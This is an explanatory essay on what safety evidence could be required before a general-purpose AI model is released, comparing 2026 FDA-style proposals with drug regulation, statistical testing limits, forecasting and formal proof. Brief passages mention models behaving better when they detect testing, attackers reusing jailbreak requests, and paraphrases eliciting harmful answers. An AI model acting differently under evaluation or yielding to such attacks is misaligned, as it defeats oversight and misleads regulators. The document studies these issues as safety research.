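# What safety evidence can be required before a general-purpose AI model is released

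## What counts as evidence that a product is safe enough

Governments keep some products off the market until someone has produced evidence about their dangers. In the United States, for example, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. AI models need no such approval there. Developers test their own models, sometimes with outside evaluators observing, and mostly decide for themselves whether to release them. In 2026, a White House official and a pioneer of modern AI each proposed changing this by following the FDA's example.

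Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, told Fox Business on 6 May 2026 that the administration was studying an executive order on new AI models. Future models that might create vulnerabilities in computer systems would go through a process and be released to the public "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). A month earlier, the AI company Anthropic had previewed Mythos, a model that could quickly find and exploit decades-old flaws in widely used software, and had limited it to a handful of partner companies, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*. MeriTalk reported that the order would probably have applied to Mythos first. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in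 Flux* (2026) took Hassett to want a review of every lab's new models, though he mentioned only those that might create vulnerabilities. The order President Trump eventually signed invites vetting but does not require it, as 560 The Answer's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* (2026) reported in June.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, made a broader proposal on 6 October 2026 on Nayeema Raza's podcast, *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*. He said that a company has to convince the FDA before it can sell a new drug, which costs about a billion dollars, and that AI should face at least as demanding a requirement, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese report of the broadcast. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer account of the same interview, adds that Hinton had come across the idea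 at a closed briefing for US senators, and that he does not want AI development to stop and compares regulation more to a steering wheel than to a brake.

Hassett wanted a government process aimed at one kind of danger, and Hinton wanted developers to be responsible for proving safety before they release anything. As reported, neither specified what a developer would have to submit. In *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, Shibu (2026) asked what it would take to get approval under Hinton's proposal.

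### Four questions in one phrase

A requirement that a product be "proven safe" combines four questions that people can disagree about separately: what the evidence must show, who must supply it, how strong it must be, and who decides whether it is good enough.

To see the differences, suppose a company has designed a portable room heater that costs half as much to run as any other on the market. Say that existing heaters start one fire a year for every 100,000 in use, and that the company expects to sell two million.

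Under an absence-of-harm standard, a company would have to show that its new heater causes no serious harm before selling it. No heater now on sale would meet this standard, since one fire is enough to fail it. A milder standard would require only that the new heater carry no more risk than existing ones. If two million existing heaters start twenty fires a year, a new heater that did the same would pass. The corresponding idea in debates about AI is marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. A product can meet this milder standard and still increase total harm. If buyers replace their old heaters with new ones, the number of fires stays the same. But if the low running cost leads two million households that never owned a heater to buy one, there will be twenty more fires a year.

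The remaining option is to ask whether the risk is acceptable. A regulator could set a ceiling, say ten fires a year, without considering the product's benefits. More often, it makes a risk-benefit judgment, deciding whether a product's expected benefits outweigh its known and possible harms for a stated use. Thirty fires might be tolerable if the heater saves many old people from the cold, and ten might be too many if it does nothing that competing heaters can't. Drug law takes roughly this approach, so Hassett's phrase, read literally, would set a stricter standard for an AI model than the FDA sets for a drug.

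The burden of proof determines who must supply the evidence and who loses if it is lacking, so the same gap in evidence can lead to opposite outcomes. Suppose nobody has yet run a company's new heaters for longer than a week. If the company has to show that the heaters are safe, it can't sell them yet. If a consumer agency has to show that they are dangerous, they stay in the shops until the agency has collected enough evidence of fire damage to make a case.

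Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much is learned about a product, because a company that cannot sell without evidence will pay to produce it. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research organization that studies AI policy, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who observed that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to research them. The institute suggests thinking about the opacity and unreliability of AI systems in the same way. This argument about incentives is persuasive, and it answers the objection that the science of testing models is too young for such a rule, since the rule would help the science develop. But it does not guarantee that the tests regulators most want can be devised.

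The level of proof is how strong the evidence must be, and it depends on how confident the decision-maker wants to be. The heater company might offer its chief engineer's signed opinion, or it might run a thousand heaters for a year and report that none caught fire. But a heater ten times as dangerous as its rivals would get through the same trial without a fire about nine times out of ten. A severe standard with a low level of proof can be easier to satisfy than a lenient one with a high level. For example, the company could swear to the heater's harmlessness in an afternoon. To establish with high confidence that the heater starts fewer than one fire per 100,000 units a year, it would have to run several hundred thousand of them for a year.

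Someone then has to decide whether the product is safe enough. That can be the company, a laboratory the company pays, an agency with the power to refuse approval, or a court after the product has caused harm. According to 虎嗅网, Hinton objects that AI developers currently act as both player and referee, and he wants independent assessment.

A reviewer also needs enough money and staff to check the evidence. The most likely reviewer for Hassett's process was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department's standards institute. By May 2026 CAISI had completed 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Federal News Network. It had about 30 staff and had received $30 million since 2024. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with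 Trump, called it "chronically underfunded" and proposed $50 million to $100 million a year. The Federation of American Scientists had earlier proposed up to $155 million a year, with at least as much again to set it up. Hinton's billion dollars is what a company spends to get one drug approved, not what a regulator spends to review it, but a body with $30 million would struggle to check evidence gathered on anything like that scale.

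The reviewer's purpose also matters. Some in Congress want intelligence agencies to have early access to advanced models. Tech Policy Press objected that a model has not passed a safety review just because the National Security Agency ran a classified evaluation before it went on sale. The agency has learned what the model can do but the public has not, and nobody has asked whether the model is safe for the people who will use it.

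The two proposals look less alike once the four matters are separated. In the same interview, Hassett described a joint effort by government and industry to test Mythos "left and right to make sure that it doesn't cause any harm" to American businesses or the American government. This is a no-harm standard, but it covers only those two groups. He did not say who would bear the burden of proof. Hinton put the burden on the developer and left the decision to a regulator. It is less clear what he would require the developer to prove, but 虎嗅网 explains the drug model as requiring proof that risks are within an acceptable range, which is a considerably weaker standard than no harm.

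Other versions of the idea make the standard even less clear. BBC Science Focus' *The threat of AI is real* includes a proposal that a company should have to convince a regulator, preferably one staffed by independent scientists, both that its product is safe and that its benefits are greater than its risks. If "safe" means free of serious harm, the second condition is almost redundant, because hardly any risk remains to outweigh. For both conditions to make sense, "safe" has to mean something weaker, and the proposal needs a definition of it.

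### What a general-purpose model is

Unlike a heater, which has one job, a general-purpose AI model can be used for many different tasks, most of which its developer did not choose. Frontier models are those among the most capable at a given time, and the usual examples are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of the difficulty in approving these models comes from how developers make them.

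A general-purpose AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for turning an input into an output. Training begins with a large amount of text. The model predicts the next fragment of a passage, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. After enough repetitions, the model can continue a legal contract, a proof or a computer program. No one programmed these skills individually or has a complete list of them.

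Developers then train the model further to make it useful and well behaved. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which people or software score the model's answers and an algorithm makes the kinds that scored well more likely. According to 虎嗅网's account of Raza's interview with Hinton, he said a developer cannot simply write in a rule that the model must never hurt people because the model has already learned from human writing, which contains lying, manipulation and violence along with kindness. He compares it to a child who grows up among liars and whose parents then insist on honesty. The later lesson may take hold, but one should not assume that it has erased the earlier one.

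The product can also change after training ends. The developer can change the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, add filters that block some requests, or connect the model to a web browser or a computer where it can run programs. Business customers can build it into their own products, and some can train it further on their own data. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of weights, instructions, filters and tools, and the combination on offer a few months later may be different. A tablet sold in a pharmacy, by comparison, has the same formula as the one tested in the trial. Under approval regulation, the government sets minimum experiments and makes a license depend at least partly on them. Carpenter (2024) argues that this approach suits frontier AI poorly in some respects, partly because the regulated product is hard to define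 and partly because nobody can attach reliable probabilities to some of the possible harms.

Developers release models in two main ways. Most keep the weights on their own servers, or on a cloud company's, and let users send requests over the internet. The developer can then monitor use, close accounts, change the filters and switch the model off. It can also limit who has access, as Anthropic did when it confined Mythos to partner companies. Other developers publish the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or get them back. Even if a model never leaves its developer's servers, others may reproduce some of its abilities by training a smaller and cheaper model on its outputs, a technique known as distillation.

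A model can also be dangerous before its release. When Raza asked whether a model too dangerous to publish might get out on its own, Hinton pointed out that a file of weights does nothing by itself. The risk starts when the company runs the model to test it, and it then becomes critical that the test environment is properly sealed. Drug trials are somewhat similar, since volunteers take the drug before anyone knows that it is safe.

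For these reasons, the developer can't list every use of a general-purpose model. The heater company can list nearly everything people will do with its product, including foolish things such as drying laundry on it, but users of a general-purpose model can ask for anything they can describe. Hinton told Raza about a use that no developer would have listed. He had taken a half-formed idea about the wake-sleep algorithm, a method for training neural networks that he had worked on thirty years before, and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT. The model pointed out a problem, suggested an experiment, and ran it on a small set of data and then, within minutes, on a larger one.

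One can list broad categories of use, such as "scientific research" or "programming", but they don't separate safe uses from dangerous ones. For example, finding an old flaw in widely used software is programming, whether the person wants to repair the flaw or use it to break in. Most of the work that defenders and attackers ask the model to do is the same.

### What drug regulators do

"Just like an FDA drug" suggests a single gate before the market. Drug regulators in fact rely on four practices, and two of them, watching for harm and withdrawing drugs, begin only after approval:

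- They weigh a drug's benefits against its risks for a stated use, called its indication: a disease, a group of patients and a dose.
- They watch for harm after approval, by searching reports and medical records for injuries that occur more often than expected.
- They restrict use through the label, which sets out who may take the drug, for what and under what conditions.
- They withdraw a drug, or have its maker withdraw it, when later evidence turns against it.

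Each practice depends on certain conditions. Weighing benefits against risks requires knowing what the product will be used for, and a general-purpose model has no fixed use. Monitoring for harm requires someone who can recognize an injury and connect it to the product, as a doctor can connect a patient's rash to a drug. A label restricts use only to the extent that doctors, pharmacists or sellers act on it, and a withdrawal works only if someone can still take the product back.

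## Why testing cannot prove the absence of harm

A developer who wants to show that a model is harmless can test it on many requests and report that nothing went wrong. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how many requests the developer tested.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a fraction p of the requests it receives. It gets through one test without a failure with probability 1 − p, and through n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. To find the largest p that is still compatible with a clean run, the tester asks when the run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

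(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n. A model whose true rate was exactly at this bound would pass all n tests by luck one time in twenty. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but n tests without a failure can't distinguish these cases.

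Ten thousand clean tests therefore cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 uses. If people use the model 100 million times a day, that rate could mean 30,000 failures a day. A bound of one in a billion would require three billion clean tests. The smallest test in the table has 520 prompts, the same number as AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures this allows per day at 100 million uses |
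|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | about 570,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | one every ten days |

No finite number of tests brings the bound to zero, so testing alone cannot meet an absence-of-harm standard for any product. Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the drug may still cause it in one patient per thousand. The rule has appeared in the medical literature since 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, warns against concluding that a treatment does not cause a harm because no cases were observed. Reviewers should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the harm, how many patients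 they followed, and for how long.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when computers began to control aircraft. Some safety-critical equipment had to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure.

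In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy could expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

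Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

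Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failure should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, the odds of surviving another 1,000 are even, and even odds of surviving a billion hours would take a billion hours of failure-free observation. An observer with strong prior confidence in the program could watch for less time, but would need other evidence to justify that confidence.

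A good track record gives only limited assurance that the next model will be safe. If a company's method has succeeded n times out of n, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer that has released nine safe models, that is 10/11, which leaves a one in eleven chance that the tenth is unsafe. This estimate also assumes that the tenth model resembles the other nine, but developers build new frontier models to do things that the old ones couldn't.

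AI models can be tested faster than flight computers. A flight computer has to be tested over hours of flight, but a chatbot answers in seconds, and a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three billion tests amount to thirty days of use at 100 million uses a day, so a large developer could conceivably run them, but it would then need someone to judge all the answers.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to their argument two decades later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle", which decides whether an output is correct, had then become more important. The oracle for three billion answers would have to be another program. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a million, people would have to read 3,000 false alarms. If it consistently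 missed one kind of harmful answer, the test would record none of them, however many the model gave.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The rule of three applies only if the tests resemble real use and are independent of one another, and if people use the same product that the developer tested. All three conditions are harder to meet with general-purpose models.

A product's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system failed at very different rates at different sites, and that nobody knew how to use results from one environment to predict reliability in another. Prediction is even harder for a model's developer because users keep finding new uses for the model. Logs from an earlier model help, but they contain few of the requests that only the new model can handle. A model may also detect that it is being tested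 and behave better than it otherwise would.

Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had an AI model reword about 300 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without any attempt at trickery. They estimated that Phi-4, a small open-weight model, would give a harmful answer about once in a million times when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% of the time for one paraphrase of that request. A tester who used only the original wording would have learned almost nothing about the risk from the paraphrase.

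Test prompts are not independent when they are variations on a few themes. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 prompts from 50 templates, and the model responds the same way to every prompt from a given template. The developer then effectively has 50 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 6% instead of 0.03%.

Testers can also miss harmful answers by asking each question only once, because language models normally choose their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. Even for the model that did best, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Turning the randomness down does not solve the problem.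 *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports failures in about 5.5% of answers from a small Gemma model with the randomness setting at zero.

For AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, it is not obvious what counts as one test. Evaluators often divide a dangerous task, such as an agent setting up its own servers, into milestones. They start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone and see whether it gets past that milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a case in which an agent failed ten times at each of a task's four milestones. It calculates how many attempts the agent could make in real use before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. The limit is 169 attempts if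 every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent does no better from the states it reaches by itself than from the ones the evaluators prepared, which the test does not check.

The product also changes. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a repair can introduce a new fault, possibly worse than the old one, so engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time to regain confidence in it. Strictly speaking, a developer that adjusts a filter after 9,999 clean tests has to start counting again. Developers change instructions, filters and tools too often to restart each time. They can reasonably argue that a small change leaves most of the old evidence intact, but this is a judgment about how the model works, which the clean tests do not support.

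Finally, the calculation applies to failures that users encounter by accident, but malicious users look for them. Suppose that one request in a hundred million gets a dangerous answer. Ordinary users sending 100 million requests a day would get about one such answer a day, and most would not know what to do with it. But once an attacker has found a request that works and posted it online, anyone can send it. The request doesn't have to be reliable. If it works one time in a thousand, then by the same rule of three, someone who sends it 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting the answer at least once. A bound on the average failure rate is therefore weak evidence of what a determined person can obtain. It would be more useful to know how much time and skill an attack takes.

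### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

On a pass-or-fail test, a model that nearly gave a dangerous answer gets the same result as one that was nowhere near doing so. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used these near misses to predict failures that had not yet happened.

Their method starts with the probability p that the model gives the dangerous answer to a particular request. They can calculate it from the model's own word probabilities, or estimate it by asking many times. They convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and puts the highest probabilities on a scale where they should follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the fraction of requests that score above ψ, then extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for the highest scores

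log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the worst of n requests after release, they set S(ψ) to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ ≈ −(log n + b)/a. They then convert the score back into a probability.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Over a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%. About a third of the forecasts were too low, the more dangerous mistake when deciding whether to release a model.

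The researchers tested forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, with requests from the same source and attackers who did not adapt to the model. They thought forecasting for billions of requests would require only slightly more extrapolation. But going from a thousand tests to a billion requests is a millionfold increase, and the forecast is reliable only if the line stays straight over that whole range.

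Later evidence suggests that this forecasting method often fails. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to toxic prompts that real people had sent to chatbots, predicting how likely a model was to begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to predict the worst of 2,050 and were off by a factor of about 60.

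The method can fail badly when real use includes a rare kind of request that is missing from the test, because the line then describes only the common kinds. A better formula won't help if the model's responses to common requests are of little use for predicting its responses to rare ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore tried changing the model instead of the formula. They trained it to make the forecasts accurate, and in a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60. In an early version of the training, however, the forecasts improved partly because the model became less safe, and its highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They prevented this by blocking changes that would raise a risk score. A regulator who rewarded accurate forecasts would need a similar precaution, or a separate limit on the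 risk. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the technique would work on a frontier model.

Angell and colleagues found a way to measure the near misses with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from the altered model, and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply repeating the requests would have required. They also predicted the worst case on unseen requests well, but they had split a pool of paraphrases at random, so most of the unseen requests probably closely resembled requests in the test set. The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send the model messages cannot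 use it.

Forecasting is most useful as a warning. If a developer extrapolates from its test results and finds that the model is likely to give a dangerous answer within a week of release, the developer has a good reason to wait, even though the model has not failed any test. A reassuring forecast is much weaker evidence, because the tests may have left out the requests that matter most.

### Formal proof

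A proof could in principle cover every possible input, including those nobody thought to test. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of approaches based on this idea, and argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety guarantees that justify high confidence. Such a guarantee needs a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, an exact statement of what must not happen, and a proof that a computer can check.

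A strong objection to formal verification used to be that few engineers could use the tools and that verified software took an enormous amount of work. Computer-checked proofs became much easier to produce in 2026, as AI systems got better at writing them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) predicts that coding agents will make it practical to prove the security of many infrastructure components where this was previously infeasible. Developers could use such proofs for the software that guards a model's weights, or for the sealed environment where they test the model.

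For some safeguards, almost the only remaining obstacle to a proof is defining "harm" formally. The developer can place a small program between the model and the user and prove that this program never lets a forbidden output through, without proving anything about the billions of numbers inside the model. If the forbidden output is one particular sentence, the proof is easy and the guarantee is absolute, but it is useless because the model can produce the same information in other words. The developer wants to forbid serious help to someone who intends harm, and nobody knows how to express that in logic, especially since attackers and defenders often ask for the same help.

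*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, reports that properties that depend on meaning typically have no analytical form. It also reports that formal verification scales badly, which makes it harder to prove anything about the model itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that a physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write the method as a program, but can't write down how they recognize their mother. Recognizing a harmful answer seems much more like recognizing one's mother.

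AI can help write specifications as well as proofs, but errors in a specification are harder to notice than errors in a proof. A computer can check that a proof matches its specification, but a person still has to decide whether the specification is the right one. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents that act in the physical world, describes a case study in which GPT-5 usually wrote formal models with correct syntax, but whether those models expressed the intended meaning remained unresolved.

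Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that even a correct proof applies to a description of the product, which may differ from the product itself. Bridge builders allow for such differences by making the bridge stronger than their calculations require, but software has no obvious equivalent. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. For a proof that a chatbot causes no harm, the description would also have to include the people who read its answers and what they do next.

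Proof is more promising when developers can state the limits clearly. *When the World Is the Test Suite* describes RoboGuard, which translates safety rules into formulas about what may happen over time and uses them to correct a robot's plans. Similarly, a developer could prove that an agent can't spend more than $100 without approval, or delete files outside one folder. But blocking unsafe actions can also stop an agent from finishing its work.

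Some critics think proving that an AI system is safe is mathematically impossible. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. It also argues that real-world safety rules contain more information than any feasible neural network can store, and concludes that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the usual engineering sense. According to *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), no universal procedure can certify highly expressive systems without error, in every case and in a feasible amount of time. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that any fixed verifier must fail to certify some cases that comply with a policy, however much computing power it has.

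Making proofs easier to produce does not remove these limits, but they are less damaging to the proposal than they appear, because they mostly apply to procedures that have to work for every system. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers often prove that a particular one will. A regulator could accept a verifier that rejects some safe systems, and developers could design their systems to be easy to verify. The argument about the information in safety rules is more worrying, because if it is even roughly right, a complete definition of harm may be too long for anyone to write.

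### Claims that tests can support

Clean tests can be strong evidence about harms that are fairly common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), by a researcher at a security company's lab, calculates how much a clean result on 520 prompts should raise the odds that a model has half a given failure rate rather than the full rate. The result multiplies the odds of 0.5% over 1% by about 14, but the odds of one in 2,000 over one in 1,000 by only 1.3. At one in 100,000, it is practically worthless. A clean result on 100,000 prompts can at least double the odds for rates down to about 1.4 in 100,000. More prompts lower this limit but do not remove it.

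Better tests can help more than additional ones. Kaur considers a red-team campaign, a deliberate attempt to make a model misbehave, that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe are multiplied by nine, about the same effect as 4,400 prompts with no harmful output when testing for a failure rate of one in 1,000. These percentages are invented for illustration. Measuring them for a real campaign would require a collection of models already known to be safe or unsafe, and nobody has one for the most serious harms. Showing that a model is dangerous is much easier, since a single reproducible failure shows that it can produce the harmful output.

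A regulator could still require developers to make exact claims. For example, a developer might report that it took 10,000 requests at random from last month's traffic, ran them on a particular version with particular filters, and found no dangerous medical advice. If doctors find that the automatic grader catches nine out of ten dangerous answers, and its misses are random, the 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3.3 in 10,000. This is useful evidence about ordinary patients' questions, but it does not cover attackers or a new version with access to medical records.

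The regulator would also have to track how many such claims a developer makes. If a developer tests for 20 kinds of harm, and the model's true failure rate for each is at the 95% bound, about one test will pass by luck. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) gives some of the methods for bounding many unobserved risks together.

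The lowest failure rate that testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much someone is willing to spend. Littlewood and Strigini therefore objected to readers who had attributed a universal limit to them. When a requirement is beyond what testing can demonstrate, they saw three honest options: use the system with limited confidence that it meets the requirement, don't use it, or set a less demanding requirement, at least for its early years. They regarded the last as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, which engineers should not disguise by claiming more than their tests had shown.

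## What drug regulators accept before approval

Companies can meet the US legal requirement for drug approval with a few thousand patients and a few years of work. The FDA regularly approves drugs it knows will injure some of the people who take them.

### The legal standard

Section 355 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code requires a company applying to sell a new drug to submit the drug's ingredients, manufacturing methods and proposed label, along with full reports of its studies. The FDA must refuse the application if the company has not run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe, or if the tests do not show that it is. It must also refuse if it has too little information to decide whether the drug is safe.

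By law, regulators judge whether a drug is safe under the conditions on its proposed label. A company might have to show, for example, that a drug is safe for adults with rheumatoid arthritis who take 10 milligrams a day. It does not have to show that the drug is safe for children, or at ten times the dose. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for other purposes, which is known as off-label use.

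Congress introduced the safety rule in 1938 and in 1962 added a requirement that drugs be effective. Since then, according to a Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, FDA has had to refuse approval, and withdraw earlier approvals, when a drug lacks "substantial evidence" that it works for its intended use. The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative sold in dozens of countries caused severe birth defects. FDA had kept thalidomide off the US market because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, was not satisfied with the safety data. Although the disaster was about safety, Congress had reason to demand proof of benefit. If every drug carries some risk, a drug that does nothing has no benefit to outweigh that risk.

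The statute defines substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly conclude that the drug will do what its label claims. "Well-controlled" means researchers compare patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, ideally after assigning them at random. The definition sets no minimum number of patients or maximum error rate.

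US drug law defines the kind of study that proves a drug's benefit, but it has no matching definition for safety and requires only whatever tests are reasonably applicable. A rule that AI models be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" would therefore use the less specific part of the standard.

### What each trial phase can detect

A company tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals before giving it to people. It sends the results to the FDA with a plan for the first human trial, which can normally begin 30 days later. Human testing then goes through three phases before approval, and sometimes a fourth afterwards. The table shows typical trial sizes, and its last column applies the rule of three to a side effect that no participant had.

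| Phase | Participants | Main purpose | 95% upper bound on the unseen side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Find a tolerable dose and see how the body handles the drug | 15% to 3% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Look for signs of benefit and common side effects | 1%, with 300 patients |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | Compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment | 1% to 0.1% |
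| 4 | Thousands, after approval | Look for rare and delayed harms | 0.03%, with 10,000 patients |

Regulators have been open about what these trials will miss. ICH is the body through which American, European and Japanese regulators agree on common requirements with drug companies. Its *Population Exposure* (1995) sets out how many people should take a drug before approval if patients will use it for more than six months for a condition that is not life-threatening. FDA adopted the guideline in the United States as *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995).

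ICH expected about 1,500 people to take the drug in all, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for at least a year. Trials of this size should be enough to characterize harms that affect about 1% of patients within three months, but ICH did not expect them to characterize harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. If none of the 100 long-term patients has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no higher than 3%. At a 3% rate, 30,000 people would have serious reactions if a million took the drug for a year.

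If a drug quickly causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that none of the 1,500 people in the trials will be affected. If it harms one in 1,000, but only after eleven months of use, the 100 long-term patients will probably all be unharmed, and the company will learn of the problem from patients who take the drug after approval.

Doctors may also see a harm without recognizing that the drug caused it. Suppose 1% of patients would have a heart attack each year without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.5%. In a one-year trial with 750 patients on the drug and 750 on a placebo, researchers should expect about eleven heart attacks in the drug group and seven or eight in the placebo group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They would need nearly 8,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If a million people took the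 drug, it would cause 5,000 additional heart attacks a year. A slight increase in a common illness can therefore do more damage than a rare and unusual side effect, and can be harder to detect.

ICH wanted more patients than its standard numbers if animal studies or related drugs had raised concerns, if the benefit was small, or if only a few of the people treated would benefit, as with some preventive drugs for healthy people. It allowed fewer if the disease was rare. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required companies to monitor the drug after approval. ICH acknowledged that it chose the figure of 100 long-term patients largely by judgment.

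### How FDA weighs benefits against risks

FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) states that all drugs can have adverse effects, so showing that a drug is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks. FDA reviewers organize this judgment under four headings: the condition, the current treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks along with ways to manage them. Under each heading they record the evidence and uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. They then write an overall conclusion, without using a formula or passing score.

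The first two headings can decide the outcome, even though they don't concern the drug itself. FDA will accept more risk and uncertainty when a disease is serious and existing treatments don't work. It accepts less when patients have safer options, or when the people taking the drug are healthy. The same rate of liver damage might be acceptable in a treatment for an otherwise untreatable cancer but unacceptable in another hay fever pill.

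Thalidomide eventually passed this kind of test. In 2006 the FDA approved it, in combination with the steroid dexamethasone, for newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, an incurable and usually fatal cancer of the bone marrow. The drug was already known to cause birth defects, and the main trial, in about 200 patients, showed that the combination also carried a serious risk of blood clots. According to the drug's US label, 22.5% of patients on the combination developed clots in their veins, compared with 4.9% of those on dexamethasone alone. The cancer responded in about half of the patients on the combination and in a little over a third of those on dexamethasone alone. For every 100 patients, adding thalidomide produced about 16 more responses and 18 more blood clots.

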